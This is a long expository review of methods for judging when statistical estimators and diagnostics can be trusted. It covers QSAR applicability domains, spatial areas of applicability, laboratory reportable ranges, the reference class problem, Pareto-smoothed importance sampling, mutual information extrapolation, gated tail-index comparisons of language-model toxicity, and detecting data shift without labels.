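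Extending a map beyond its outermost cells is riskier because there is no tested cell on the far side. Extrapolation can also occur within the map's apparent limits. If one axis has eight values and another has five, varying each alone from a starting cell tests only 12 of the 40 combinations. Predicting the other 28 requires assuming that the two effects add. This assumption fails for the variance interval. A larger sample does no harm with normal data, and heavy tails do limited harm in a small sample, but coverage drops sharply when a large sample has heavy tails.

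*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* suggests a check that takes little computation. Researchers predict the result in the untested far corner of the simulation design, then run that cell. If the prediction is wrong, they have to explore further. None of the 100 articles in the review used this check.

Theory can justify extending some test results to untested conditions. The limits for the largest eigenvalue depend on d and n only through their ratio, so a test with 100 sensors and 100 rounds is evidence about 1,000 sensors and 1,000 rounds, but not about 1,000 sensors and 100 rounds.

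Another option is to use several estimators, each mapped for a narrow range of conditions, instead of extending one to cover them all. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) proposes this for machines whose behavior changes with conditions, such as vehicles on dry and icy roads. Each local model has a declared domain and error criterion, and a monitor reports when no model fits the current data. Engineers freeze each model after validation, because retraining would produce a new estimator that the old map does not describe. The paper presents a design and leaves empirical validation as a separate task.

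### Applicability domains in chemistry

Quantitative structure–activity relationship models (QSARs) predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from numbers that describe its structure. Regulators sometimes accept these predictions in place of animal tests. Chemists usually cannot generate artificial chemicals with known toxicity, so they map the conditions under which a QSAR works by comparing new chemicals with those in its training data.

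In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for validating QSARs for regulatory use. A model should have:

- a defined endpoint, which is the property it predicts;
- an unambiguous algorithm;
- a defined domain of applicability;
- appropriate measures of goodness of fit, robustness and predictive power;
- a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

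The principles require a defined domain but let the modeler choose how to define it. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, a QSAR prediction can replace a test only if the chemical falls within the model's domain and other conditions are met.

One common rule uses leverage, the distance term in the formula for regression prediction intervals. With p structural descriptors and n training chemicals, the average leverage is (p + 1)/n, and the rule flags any chemical whose leverage is more than three times that. For 4 descriptors and 50 chemicals, the cutoff is 0.3. A prediction interval at the cutoff is only about 9% wider than at average leverage, so the rule withholds predictions that would barely stand out by interval width alone.

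Distance from the center can miss gaps in the data. For example, *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* shows that weekdays and weekends form separate clusters in the Chicago ridership data. A day between them could lie near the overall center and count as typical, although the training data contain few days like it.

### The area of applicability in spatial models

Ecologists have a similar problem when they map a variable across a continent from field plots. The plots cluster in places researchers can reach, but the model predicts a value for every pixel. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) proposes a rule for which pixels to leave blank. The rule uses each pixel's distance to the nearest training point, so it also detects gaps within the training data.

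They first put all predictors, such as temperature and rainfall, on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They then multiply each predictor by its importance in the trained model, so that a difference in an irrelevant predictor counts for little. For a new pixel k, the dissimilarity index is

DI = (distance from k to the nearest training point) / (average distance between all pairs of training points).

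An index of 0 means that the pixel has the same predictor values as some training point. An index above 1 means that the pixel's distance to its nearest training point is greater than the average distance between training points.

The cutoff comes from cross-validation, in which the modeler splits the data into groups called folds and predicts each fold using a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index for every training point, using its nearest neighbor from a different fold. These values measure how unfamiliar the test cases were when the model's error was estimated. The cutoff is the largest value left after removing outliers, defined as those above the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the 25th and 75th percentiles are 0.1 and 0.3, for example, the cutoff cannot exceed 0.6. Pixels within the cutoff form the area of applicability, where the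 cross-validation error should hold on average. The software manual on R-universe, built in May 2026, still gives this rule.

The preprint (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) used a different cutoff, the 95th percentile, because in 972 simulations of an invented environmental variable across Europe, the true error inside the resulting area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average. In one simulation, the cross-validation error was 0.08 on a variable that ran from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

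The area depends on how the modeler forms the folds. In another simulation, the training points were tightly clustered. When Meyer and Pebesma assigned points to folds at random, most test points had a close neighbor in the training data, so the estimated error and the area were both small. Both were larger when they held out whole clusters.

| Folds | Cross-validation error | True error inside the area | Size of the area |
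|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 0.021 | 0.024 | Smaller |
| Whole clusters | 0.039 | 0.043 | Larger |

Both pairs of numbers are valid, but it would be a mistake to quote the error from random folds for the larger area or for the whole map.

Cross-validation with random folds can substantially understate a model's error when the training data are clustered. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, predicted the number of plant species across South America from clustered plots. With random folds, the typical error was 24 species and the model explained 71% of the variance. When they instead chose folds so that test plots were about as far from training plots as the rest of the continent is from the sampled plots, the error rose to 33 species and the explained variance fell to 47%. A simpler model with 5 of the 11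 predictors did slightly better on this harder test, with 32 species and 52%, although random folds had shown no difference between the two models.

### The reportable range of a clinical laboratory

Clinical laboratories can check a test's range directly, because they can buy or prepare samples with known concentrations. U.S. federal regulations define the reportable range as the span of results over which a laboratory can establish or verify the accuracy of its measurements. Before reporting patient results from a new FDA-cleared test, a laboratory must verify on site the manufacturer's claims about accuracy, precision and reportable range. If it modifies the test or develops its own, it must establish these figures itself. For most quantitative tests, it must then recheck the calibration at least every six months with samples near the bottom, middle and top of the range.

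The laboratory has only three points and interpolates between them. It can do so because the instrument's response to concentration is usually smooth, and the initial validation checks this at more points. The laboratory does not extend the range beyond the highest and lowest samples it has checked.

If a result falls above the range, the laboratory does not report the instrument's number. It can report "greater than" the upper limit, or it can dilute the sample, measure it again and multiply by the dilution factor. Suppose the range for glucose ends at 500 mg/dL. A sample diluted to a quarter of its strength might read 240, which gives 960 for the original. This works only if the laboratory has validated the dilution, since diluting blood also lowers the concentration of everything else in it. Laboratories therefore distinguish the range that the instrument measures directly from the wider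 range that they can report with dilution. Dilution does not help when a result falls below the lower limit, so laboratories usually report it as "less than" that limit.

Checking each substance against its own range can let a bad sample through. *Assessing Model Applicability* finds unusual blood panels with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average while allowing for correlations between the variables, and sets the cutoff at the 99.9th percentile of the training data. The most extreme panel had a sodium of 83 and a glucose of 1,500, compared with usual values of around 140 and 100, and every other substance was low. A sugar infusion that had leaked into the sample would produce this pattern. The instrument might have measured such a sample correctly, but the results would not reflect the patient's blood.

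### Near cases can be wrong and far cases right

Chemists and ecologists use distance as a substitute for error, which they cannot observe in new cases. Error often rises with distance. In Meyer and Pebesma's example with the errors of 0.07 and 0.38, the correlation between the index and the true error was 0.71. But they had made the variable being predicted an exact function of the predictors, so most errors came from gaps in the data. They expect a weaker relation when the predictors explain less of the variable.

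A near case can be wrong because distance measures only the recorded inputs, which still looked normal on the first day of Chicago's ridership collapse. (Tests that compare a whole batch of new data with the old can detect some shifts that no single case reveals.)

A prediction far from the data can still be right because the relation may continue unchanged there. If ridership rises linearly with population, a linear model will work in a city larger than any in its training data. Meyer and Pebesma accept that predictions outside their area of applicability may be accurate, but remove them because nobody has measured the error there. Such cases are "not assessable", and some of the abstentions will be false because the withheld predictions were accurate.

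The distance depends on choices that have little effect on the prediction. Meyer and Pebesma used a random forest, which splits each predictor at thresholds, so replacing rainfall with its logarithm barely changes the output but can greatly change the dissimilarity index. The index also treats a pixel next to one isolated training point like a pixel next to hundreds. Meyer and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the local point density, the number of training points within the cutoff distance.

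In high dimension, distance can fail to reveal a large change in one input. With 100 independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two ordinary cases is about 14.1, with a standard deviation of about 1. If one input of a new case is three standard deviations from its average, the typical distance rises only to about 14.4. That increase is well within the normal variation, even if the model relies on that one input. Weighting the inputs by importance helps, though Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that they have no formal argument for their weights.

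### How many conditions a study must sample

The engineers' simulation covered every cell of a grid. Many evaluations instead apply several methods to a sample of real conditions, such as datasets, and report which method did best. The ranking might have been different with another sample. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, estimate how many conditions a study needs before its result is likely to carry over to another sample.

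External validity here means the probability that two independent studies of the same size would give results that differ by less than a stated tolerance. The measure of difference depends on the research question and can compare whole rankings, only the winners, or only the position of one method. For large studies, the tolerance at a fixed probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of conditions. Halving the tolerance therefore requires about four times as many conditions.

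This allows researchers to plan a study from a small pilot. They run a few conditions, repeatedly draw pairs of artificial studies from the results, fit the 1/√n curve, and find the number of conditions at which, say, 95% of pairs would agree. If they have run fewer than that, they run more and estimate again. Matteucci and Neumann replayed a comparison of 32 ways to turn categories into numbers for a machine learning model, adding 10 datasets at a time. With 20 datasets, they estimated that 13 were enough, and with 30 or 40 they estimated 12. Using all 40, they estimated that two studies of 13 datasets would agree 97.5% of the time.

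Studies can agree and still be wrong, because a biased estimator can repeat its bias every time. Agreement can also be uninformative. In a benchmark of language models, some tasks gave almost perfect agreement at any sample size, which can happen when most models fail most items and tie. The evidence for the planning method is still limited, since Matteucci and Neumann checked its size estimates against a known truth for only one artificial distribution. The estimate applies to new conditions only if the tested conditions are representative of them.

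### Which class does a case belong to?

Whether a pool is representative depends on the population the new case comes from, and every case belongs to many populations. A single glucose reading may come from a particular model of meter, an anemic patient, and a home in winter. The meter's error rate may differ across these populations. Deciding which rate applies to a single case is what philosophers call the reference class problem.

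*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reports a simulation that drew 30 observations from a normal distribution, computed a 95% interval for the mean, and repeated this 30,000 times. Overall, 95.0% of the intervals contained the true mean, but coverage was 91.5% among the third with the smallest standard errors and 98.0% among the third with the largest. An interval from the third with the smallest standard errors therefore belongs both to a class with 95.0% coverage and to one with 91.5%.

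The paper treats this as harmless because an analyst with a single dataset cannot tell which third it falls in. That is true if the analyst knows nothing else about the data's scatter. But an engineer who has monitored the same machine for years knows its usual scatter and can recognize a standard error that is too small by luck. For that engineer, 91.5% is the better guide. The appropriate class therefore depends partly on what the user knows.

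Hans Reichenbach's classic answer, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, so their coverage rates are estimated less precisely. If a laboratory divides 1,900 cases by five yes-or-no features, the 32 classes average about 59 cases each, and the standard error of a 95% coverage rate grows from 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Narrow classes can also overlap. Suppose an estimator's intervals contain the truth 97% of the time on one make of machine and 80% of the time in cold weather, and nobody has tested that make in the cold. Neither class lies within the other, so Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which to use, and coverage for that make in the cold could be higher or lower than both rates.

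Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argues that interpretations of probability other than frequentism either face a version of the problem or fail to explain why probability should guide action. He holds that probability is always conditional, so a single case has one probability given the make of machine and another given the weather, with no further fact about which is the true one. This is his answer to what the probability of the single case really is, but he concedes that it leaves open which of these probabilities a person should act on.

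Epistemologists face a closely related problem with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, point out that only a type of process can have a tendency, and that any one process belongs to countless types. When someone looks out of a window and recognizes a maple tree, the process is an instance of vision, of vision in good light, and of identifying trees by their leaves. A type that is too broad lumps careful observations with careless ones, while a type so narrow that it contains only this case has a reliability of either 100% or zero. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilists need a principled way to choose the type and have not found one.

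William Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, replies that the relevant type is the function from inputs to beliefs that the person's mind actually uses. A diagnostic's function is easier to identify than a mind's, because someone wrote the code. But the same code has different error rates in different populations, so knowing the function is not enough to determine the error rate. Juan Comesaña (2006), in *A Well-Founded Solution to the Generality Problem*, includes the evidence in the type, which becomes "believing this on the basis of that evidence". This resembles grouping cases by their recorded inputs. Two patients with the same strip signal but different hematocrit would still be in the same group, and the group's error rate would depend on how common anemia is among the people tested.

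Mark Heller (1995), in *The Simple Solution to the Problem of Generality*, argues that context determines the type, just as it determines how tall someone must be to count as "tall". Conee and Feldman object that ordinary contexts rarely single out one type. But a diagnostic's operators can specify the context in writing before they use the diagnostic. They can define the class by conditions that affect the error, that they can observe in each new case, and that they have tested enough. If two such classes lead to different verdicts about whether to trust an estimate, and nobody has tested their overlap, the diagnostic should abstain.

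## How can an estimator check its own reliability on the data at hand?

Simulations can show the conditions in which an estimator is reliable, but users often can't tell whether their own data meet them. Some estimators therefore come with a self-check, a second calculation on the same data that indicates whether the first is reliable. Statisticians have developed such checks for averages of reweighted random draws, for mutual information, and for the shape of a distribution's tail.

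### Averages that depend on a few draws

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution, the target p, using random draws from another, the proposal g, which is easier to sample. Each draw x is weighted by the importance ratio r(x) = p(x)/g(x), so draws that are more likely under p than under g count for more. The estimated average of a quantity h(x) is the sum of r(x)h(x) over all draws, divided by the sum of r(x).

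Suppose the target is an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the proposal is an exponential distribution with mean 1/4. Values above 3 contribute 20% of the target's mean, but the proposal produces only about six of them per million draws. About 98% of samples of 4,000 draws contain no such value, and their estimates are usually too low. When such a value occurs, its weight is over 2,000, compared with an average of 1, so that one draw can dominate the estimate.

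The ordinary standard error gives little warning because it is computed only from the sampled weights. If the sample misses the largest weights, the standard error is too small as well. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) therefore advised against judging importance sampling by its own variance estimate, and recommended a diagnostic that is not itself an importance sampling estimate.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) describes one such diagnostic. It uses the largest observed weights to infer how heavy the tail is, and so how much the unobserved weights could matter. The procedure for S draws is as follows.

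1. Take the M largest ratios, where M is the smaller of 0.2S and 3√S, rounded down. For 4,000 draws, M is 189.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these ratios exceed the next largest one. Under this distribution, the share of excesses greater than y is (1 + ky/σ)^(−1/k), where σ sets the scale and k the shape.
3. Replace each of the M ratios with the value that the fitted distribution predicts for its rank, but never with a value above the largest observed ratio. This is the smoothing in the method's name.
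4. Compare the fitted k with a threshold, and issue a warning if k is higher.

A larger k means a heavier tail. The weights have a finite variance only if k is below 0.5, and a finite mean only if k is below 1. In the exponential example, k equals 1 minus the proposal's mean, so it is 0.75 when the mean is 1/4 and 0.5 when the mean is 1/2.

### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold is the smaller of 1 − 1/log₁₀ S and 0.7. The first part limits the error of the estimate. If k is well below 0.5, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√S, as it does for an ordinary average. If k is clearly above 0.5, the error shrinks only in proportion to S^(k−1). Setting S^(k−1) to one tenth, a rule of thumb that Vehtari and colleagues checked by simulation, gives

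S = 10^(1/(1−k)), or equivalently k = 1 − 1/log₁₀ S.

The highest acceptable k is 0.5 with 100 draws, 0.67 with 1,000 and 0.7 with about 2,200. The formula for these limits also gives the number of draws needed for a given k.

| Tail shape k | Draws needed | Factor by which draws must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | about 4 |
| 0.67 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 0.7 | about 2,200 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 32 |
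| 0.9 | 10 billion | about 1,000 |

With 100,000 draws, a k of 0.79 would satisfy this formula but still fail the second part of the rule. Smoothing limits the largest weights, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. When k is above about 0.7, most of the error is bias, however many draws there are, and the standard error doesn't include it. The estimate may still be accurate, but its stated uncertainty is too small. Vehtari and colleagues found this with a model fitted to 21 days of data from a chemical plant, which they reweighted to predict each day as if that day had been left out of the fit. For a day with k near 0.79, the standard error was too small even with 100,000 draws.

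Earlier advice used the same scale regardless of the number of draws, S. It classed k values between 0.5 and 0.7 as "ok", so a user with 100 draws and a k of 0.6 would have had no reason to stop. That user now gets a warning and can remove it by collecting more draws, as long as k stays below 0.7.

The diagnostic can be useful even when theory guarantees a finite variance. Vehtari and colleagues used a normal target and a heavier-tailed proposal, for which the ratios are bounded and the true k is below zero. In 1,024 dimensions, the bound is about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any ratio a realistic sample would contain. By 128 dimensions, only a few of 10,000 draws had any practical weight. The fitted k rose above 0.7 as the dimension increased, correctly indicating that the sample behaved as if the variance were infinite.

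### What software and users do above the threshold

A common use of the method is leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts each observation when fitted to all the others. In Bayesian statistics, a fitted model is represented by a large set of random draws of its parameters. Refitting the model once per observation is slow, so analysts reweight the existing draws instead. Each draw's weight is inversely proportional to the probability it gives the omitted observation. An unusual observation produces extreme weights because only a few draws explain it poorly, and those few must represent the model fitted without it.

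The R package loo automates this. It no longer displays an effective sample size for an observation whose k exceeds the threshold. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws from the target that would give the same accuracy. It is also calculated from the observed weights, so it is too high when the largest weights are missing. The smoothing algorithm still returns the estimate with a warning, and users decide whether to use it.

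Analysts can also recompute the flagged cases exactly. Vehtari and colleagues fitted two models to each of 105 proteins measured in 283 breast tumors, which gave about 59,000 observations to leave out. Reweighting took less than a minute, while refitting for every observation would have taken 125 days. The diagnostic k exceeded 0.7 in 405 cases, or 0.7%, and refitting just those took 42 hours. The stated errors were accurate for the other cases. Of the 405, 352 came from the model that assumed normally distributed noise and 53 from the one that allowed outliers, so the warnings were also evidence against the first model.

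Leaving out a whole group is harder. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, use the same threshold to test predictions for new groups, such as patients at a hospital that the model has not seen. A typical model has parameters for each hospital, which are estimated fairly precisely with that hospital's data but could take a wide range of values without it. The existing draws are therefore a poor proposal. Reweighting the draws was often unreliable on its own, but it was much more reliable when Riha and colleagues averaged over the possible values of the hospital's parameters before computing the weights.

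### Repeating an estimate at several sample sizes

Neural estimates of mutual information have upper limits and can overfit, and a reader cannot tell from the value alone whether it has reached a limit or reflects overfitting. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a seven-step protocol that tests whether the estimate depends on the amount of data.

1. Choose an estimator, starting with InfoNCE. If it levels off near its ceiling, enlarge the batch or switch to SMILE. If the two disagree substantially, use a version of SMILE that adds noise inside the network to limit overfitting.
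2. Choose a type of network that suits the data, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Split the data at random into γ equal parts, for every γ from 1 to 10, and estimate the mutual information in each part. Begin with a network that compresses each variable to a single number.
4. For each γ, compute the mean and standard deviation of the estimates.
5. Let the network keep more numbers per variable, and repeat until the estimates stop rising.
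6. Plot the means against γ. If they lie close to a straight line, extend the line to γ = 0.
7. Report the value at γ = 0 with a prediction interval. If the line is not straight enough, report that the estimation failed.

Splitting N observations into γ parts leaves N/γ in each, so γ = 0 corresponds to infinitely many observations. Extrapolating to γ = 0 works if the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size. For example, if the mean estimates are 3.9 bits at γ = 1, 3.8 at γ = 2 and 3.7 at γ = 3, a straight line through them reaches 4.0 at γ = 0.

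Each estimate in step 3 also needs a rule for when to stop training, because the network eventually memorizes its training data and the estimate keeps rising. Abdelaleem and colleagues compute the mutual information on held-out data after each round of training and find the round at which it peaks. They report the training-data value from that round because, they argue, the held-out value tends to be too low.

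To decide whether the line is straight, they fit a curve a₀ + a₁γ + a₂γ² and calculate |a₂/a₁|. If this exceeds 0.1, they drop the largest γ and fit again. If the range shrinks to γ ≤ 5, the protocol returns "estimation unreliable". They advise against extrapolating along the curve instead, since a large quadratic term suggests that higher-order terms are large too. The limit of 0.1 is fairly loose, because at γ = 10 it allows the quadratic term to be as large as the linear one.

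In the main test, 10 hidden variables generated two sets of 500 measurements that shared 4 bits of information. The protocol estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 observations, fewer than the number of measurements in each set. This was possible because the dependence involved only 10 hidden dimensions. With 500 hidden dimensions, even about 100,000 observations were not enough.

They also tried pairs of images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Both images in a pair showed the same digit in different handwriting, one rotated and rescaled and the other covered with noise, so they shared only the digit's identity, which is log₂ 10 or about 3.3 bits. From 16,384 pairs, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. A slight bend at γ = 4, where each part has 4,096 pairs, suggested that estimates from smaller samples would be too low.

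### Errors that do not change with sample size

A straight line shows only that the estimate changes with sample size in the expected way. In the test with 500 measurements, increasing the sample from 256 to 16,384 changed the result from 4.1 ± 0.2 to 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, a narrower interval but farther from the true value of 4. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the protocol to a different neural estimator, GAN-DIME, the larger sample gave a nearly straight line and a result of 3.51 ± 0.06 bits. They say the protocol detects this bias, but nobody could have found the half-bit underestimate from the plot without knowing the true value.

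With only 256 observations, GAN-DIME did worse, at 1.14 ± 0.15 bits, but still passed the test for curvature. The problem was visible in the plot, where the fitted line lay above the points at large γ. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore added another check that the errors around the line are evenly distributed above and below it.

Abdelaleem and colleagues report results on a standard set of 40 artificial problems, where the flags can be compared with the true errors. Six of the 40 estimates were unreliable by the published criteria, but all six were within 0.04 nats of the true value. Two estimates with much larger errors passed. Both came from normally distributed data twisted into spirals, where the true value was 1.02 nats and the protocol gave 0.69 ± 0.04 in three dimensions and 0.64 ± 0.04 in five. Abdelaleem and colleagues write that the curvature check exposed these failures, but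 their table lists curvature values below the cutoff for both.

The error arose because the network had only 16 units per layer, too few to represent a spiral at any sample size. With 256 units, the estimates rose to 0.99 ± 0.05 and 1.04 ± 0.08. The check then rejected the second estimate, which was correct, after accepting the smaller network's wrong estimate for the same five-dimensional case. Changing the network's size would have exposed the error. Step 5 normally does something similar, but the protocol skips it here because the network processed both variables together and so had no compressed representation to enlarge.

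### Five gates for a claim about tails

The tail shape k is sometimes the quantity of interest instead of a diagnostic. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) asks whether k measures anything about the safety of large language models that simpler statistics miss. Two models could be equally toxic both on average and in their worst tenth of outputs, while one has a heavier tail and so a greater risk of extreme cases. Zhou had four models complete up to 30,000 text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection and scored the results with Detoxify, a classifier that returns a probability of toxicity.

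The tail index, which Zhou writes as ξ, is the same quantity as k above. The estimate comes from fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above a high threshold, usually the 95th percentile. Two models have to pass five gates before anyone compares their tail indices.

- **Equal means.** The 95% interval for the difference in mean score must lie entirely within ±0.10.
- **Equal tail size.** The 95% interval for the difference in the mean of the worst tenth must lie entirely within ±0.20.
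- **Sample size.** Each model must have enough scores above the threshold, by default at least 500.
- **Goodness of fit.** An Anderson–Darling test, which compares the data with the fitted distribution, must not reject the fit at the 5% level.
- **Stability.** The estimated index must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

The first two gates require evidence that the models are equal. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small sample can easily produce that result. If a pair passes all five gates, a difference in tail index counts only if it exceeds 0.10 and the two 95% intervals do not overlap.

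The sample size depends on the smallest difference Δ that the researcher wants to detect. In large samples, the standard error of the index is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold. For 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate, each model therefore needs

n ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)² / Δ².

If ξ is near zero and Δ is 0.10, n is about 1,570 scores above the 95th percentile. Only 5% of scores are that high, so collecting them takes about 31,400 prompts. Zhou set the limit at 30,000 prompts.

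### A difference that disappeared

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared a model with a copy whose inputs had added noise. The estimated index was 0.69 for the original and 0.97 for the copy, and both easily passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916.

The goodness-of-fit test checked only whether some generalized Pareto distribution was compatible with the data, and with 100 scores above the threshold, many were. The standard error of the pilot difference was about 0.26 by the formula, so a difference of 0.28 was unremarkable. The two intervals also overlapped widely, which would have ruled out the claim even without the sample-size gate.

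The difference of 0.009 is not strong evidence that the indices are equal either, because its margin of error is about 0.14. The second comparison had about 1,500 scores above the threshold. At an index of 0.91, the formula requires about 5,700, or roughly 115,000 prompts, and 1,570 is enough only if the index is near zero.

Both comparisons also used an unsuitable scale. Detoxify's scores cannot exceed 1, and very toxic outputs cluster just below that limit. For three of the four models without added noise, the goodness-of-fit test rejected the fit at 30,000 prompts. One model's index was 1.21 with the threshold at the 95th percentile and −1.01 with it at the 99th. Zhou then converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, the test no longer rejected any of the fits, and the indices were between −0.18 and 0. On this scale, adding noise to the inputs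 changed the index by 0.079 at the 97th percentile and 0.036 at the 98th, both below the minimum of 0.10.

The new scale also produced a misleading result. At the 97th percentile, one pair of models passed the first four gates with a difference of 0.139 and non-overlapping intervals. The pair failed the stability gate because one model's index changed by more than 0.05 when the threshold moved. A researcher who had tried only the 97th percentile could have published the difference as a finding.

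Zhou reports the final comparison at the 99th percentile, a threshold chosen after seeing the data. At that threshold, 30,000 prompts leave about 300 scores, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. The stability gate also cannot run in full, because no threshold lies two percentiles above the 99th. Only one of the six pairs of models had equal means and tail sizes. Its difference of 0.095 was just below the minimum difference, and the intervals overlapped.

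The protocol counts any failed gate as a rejection of the hypothesis. But if a pair fails for lack of data or a poor fit, its tail shapes are "not assessable", and the failure doesn't show that they are equal. Zhou partly accepts this, describing the result as no effect detected in the one suitable pair.

The protocol has not yet accepted a real difference in language model data. In a simulation with known tail shapes, the final comparison wrongly reported a difference at most 4% of the time when there was none. With about 1,500 scores per model, it detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials but one of 0.10 in fewer than half. The simulation did not test the gates for equality, fit or stability.

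### What each kind of check can reveal

These methods all test whether an answer would stay about the same after a change that should not affect it. The fitted k predicts from a single sample how much the estimate would vary between samples. The other two protocols make the change and check the result.

| What the analyst changes | Error that this can reveal | Error that this can miss |
|---|---|---|
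| Sample size | Bias that shrinks as data accumulate | A network too small for the problem at every sample size |
| Threshold | A result that holds at one cutoff only | A distortion that affects all nearby cutoffs |
| Network or model | A model too simple for the data | An assumption that all the models share |

Agreement between estimates is therefore more informative when the analyst has changed whatever is most likely to be wrong. If the main doubt concerns the network, training a second network is a better check than drawing ten subsamples.

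### Every check has its own validated range

A check is also an estimator, with its own bias, variance and assumptions. For example, if Zhou's standard error formula roughly applies to Vehtari and colleagues' fit, a fitted k of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.12 with 4,000 draws. With 100 draws, the fit uses only 20 ratios, and the standard error rises to about 0.4. Vehtari and colleagues' fitting method reduces this variation, but a k slightly below the threshold is still weak evidence that the estimate is safe.

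The two uses of the tail index also show that an estimator's validated range depends on the task. Zhou's minimum of 500 scores would rule out almost every fit in importance sampling, where reaching it would take about 28,000 draws. But Zhou wants to measure differences of 0.10, which takes more precision than Vehtari and colleagues need to tell whether k is low enough.

Zhou's stability gate has a similar problem with noise. If two models have perfectly stable tails with an index of zero, and each is scored on 30,000 prompts, moving the threshold from the 97th to the 99th percentile reduces the number of scores above it from 900 to 300. The estimated index then changes by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.05. This is about as large as the gate's tolerance, so about half of such pairs would fail. Zhou acknowledges that the tolerance has no theoretical basis.

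Checking every check would never end, so in practice analysts stop when they reach something they have better reason to trust, such as a simulation with a known answer or an exact recalculation. But Riha and colleagues found that even refitting the model without a group could give unreliable results if they handled the group's own parameters crudely. Bridge sampling, one of their more accurate methods, has its own error estimate, and they rerun it with more draws whenever that estimate exceeds 0.3.

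A second check adds little if it fails under the same conditions as the first, and no check can use information that the sample does not contain. Suppose 99% of a target distribution lies around 0 and 1% around 50, so its mean is 0.5. The proposal matches the part around 0 but puts only one draw in a million near 50. A sample of 4,000 draws has a 99.6% chance of missing the part near 50. When it does, all the observed weights are equal and show no sign of a heavy tail, and the estimate is close to 0 with a standard error of 0.016. Vehtari and colleagues accept that such cases are possible, though they report seeing none in their own applications except with very small samples. Splitting the sample or moving a threshold would not help, because every part of the data would give the same wrong estimate. An analyst could discover the error only by knowing from another source that values near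 50 occur.

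## Can a change in the data be detected without knowing the right answers?

A user who applies a diagnostic to new data usually has the inputs immediately but learns the right answers late or never. A hospital may need months to find out which of its patients were ill. Until then, it can only compare the new inputs with the old ones. This comparison can show that the inputs have changed, but not whether the same input still has the same answer.

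### Why unlabeled data can look unchanged

In pure concept shift, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes but the distribution of inputs does not. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that no test on unlabeled data can detect this. Every such test computes a statistic T(x) from the inputs. If the distribution of x stays the same, so does the distribution of T(x), and the test raises an alarm as often as before.

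*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example of a change that can be detected only by pairing inputs with their right answers. Two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, are normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. The answer is x₁²x₂ plus noise under the old rule and x₁x₂² plus noise under the new one. For inputs of 3 and 1, the answer falls from about 9 to about 3. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, found no difference in the inputs with 50,000 samples. It found none in the answers either, because swapping the two inputs turns one rule into the other. Even a user who knew how the right answers were distributed would therefore miss the change.

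Even when the inputs change, the user cannot tell from them how accuracy has changed. Suppose a medical test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and a clinic uses it on patients, half of whom are ill. Then 55% of the clinic's results are positive, and 15% of all its results are wrong. In another town, only 27% of results are positive. This could be label shift, in which the disease is rarer but the test responds to ill and healthy people as before. It could also be covariate shift, in which positive results are rarer but each result indicates the same chance of illness as before.

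| In the new town | If it is label shift | If it is covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are ill | 10% | 30% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 33% | 82% |
| Share of all results that are wrong | 19% | 13% |

The unlabeled data are the same in both columns. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use a similar example to show that a method that estimates the error correctly under one of these shifts will be wrong under the other. They also prove that labeled old data and unlabeled new data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between new inputs and their answers. If two relations remain possible, the accuracy of a classifier that follows one of them depends on which is true.

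Every method for estimating accuracy without labels therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, stated or not. Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model was wrong on 10% of the old test cases, they find the confidence level below which 10% of those cases fall. If 25% of the new cases fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 25%. In their experiments with images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods, but they acknowledge that the method must fail for some shifts.

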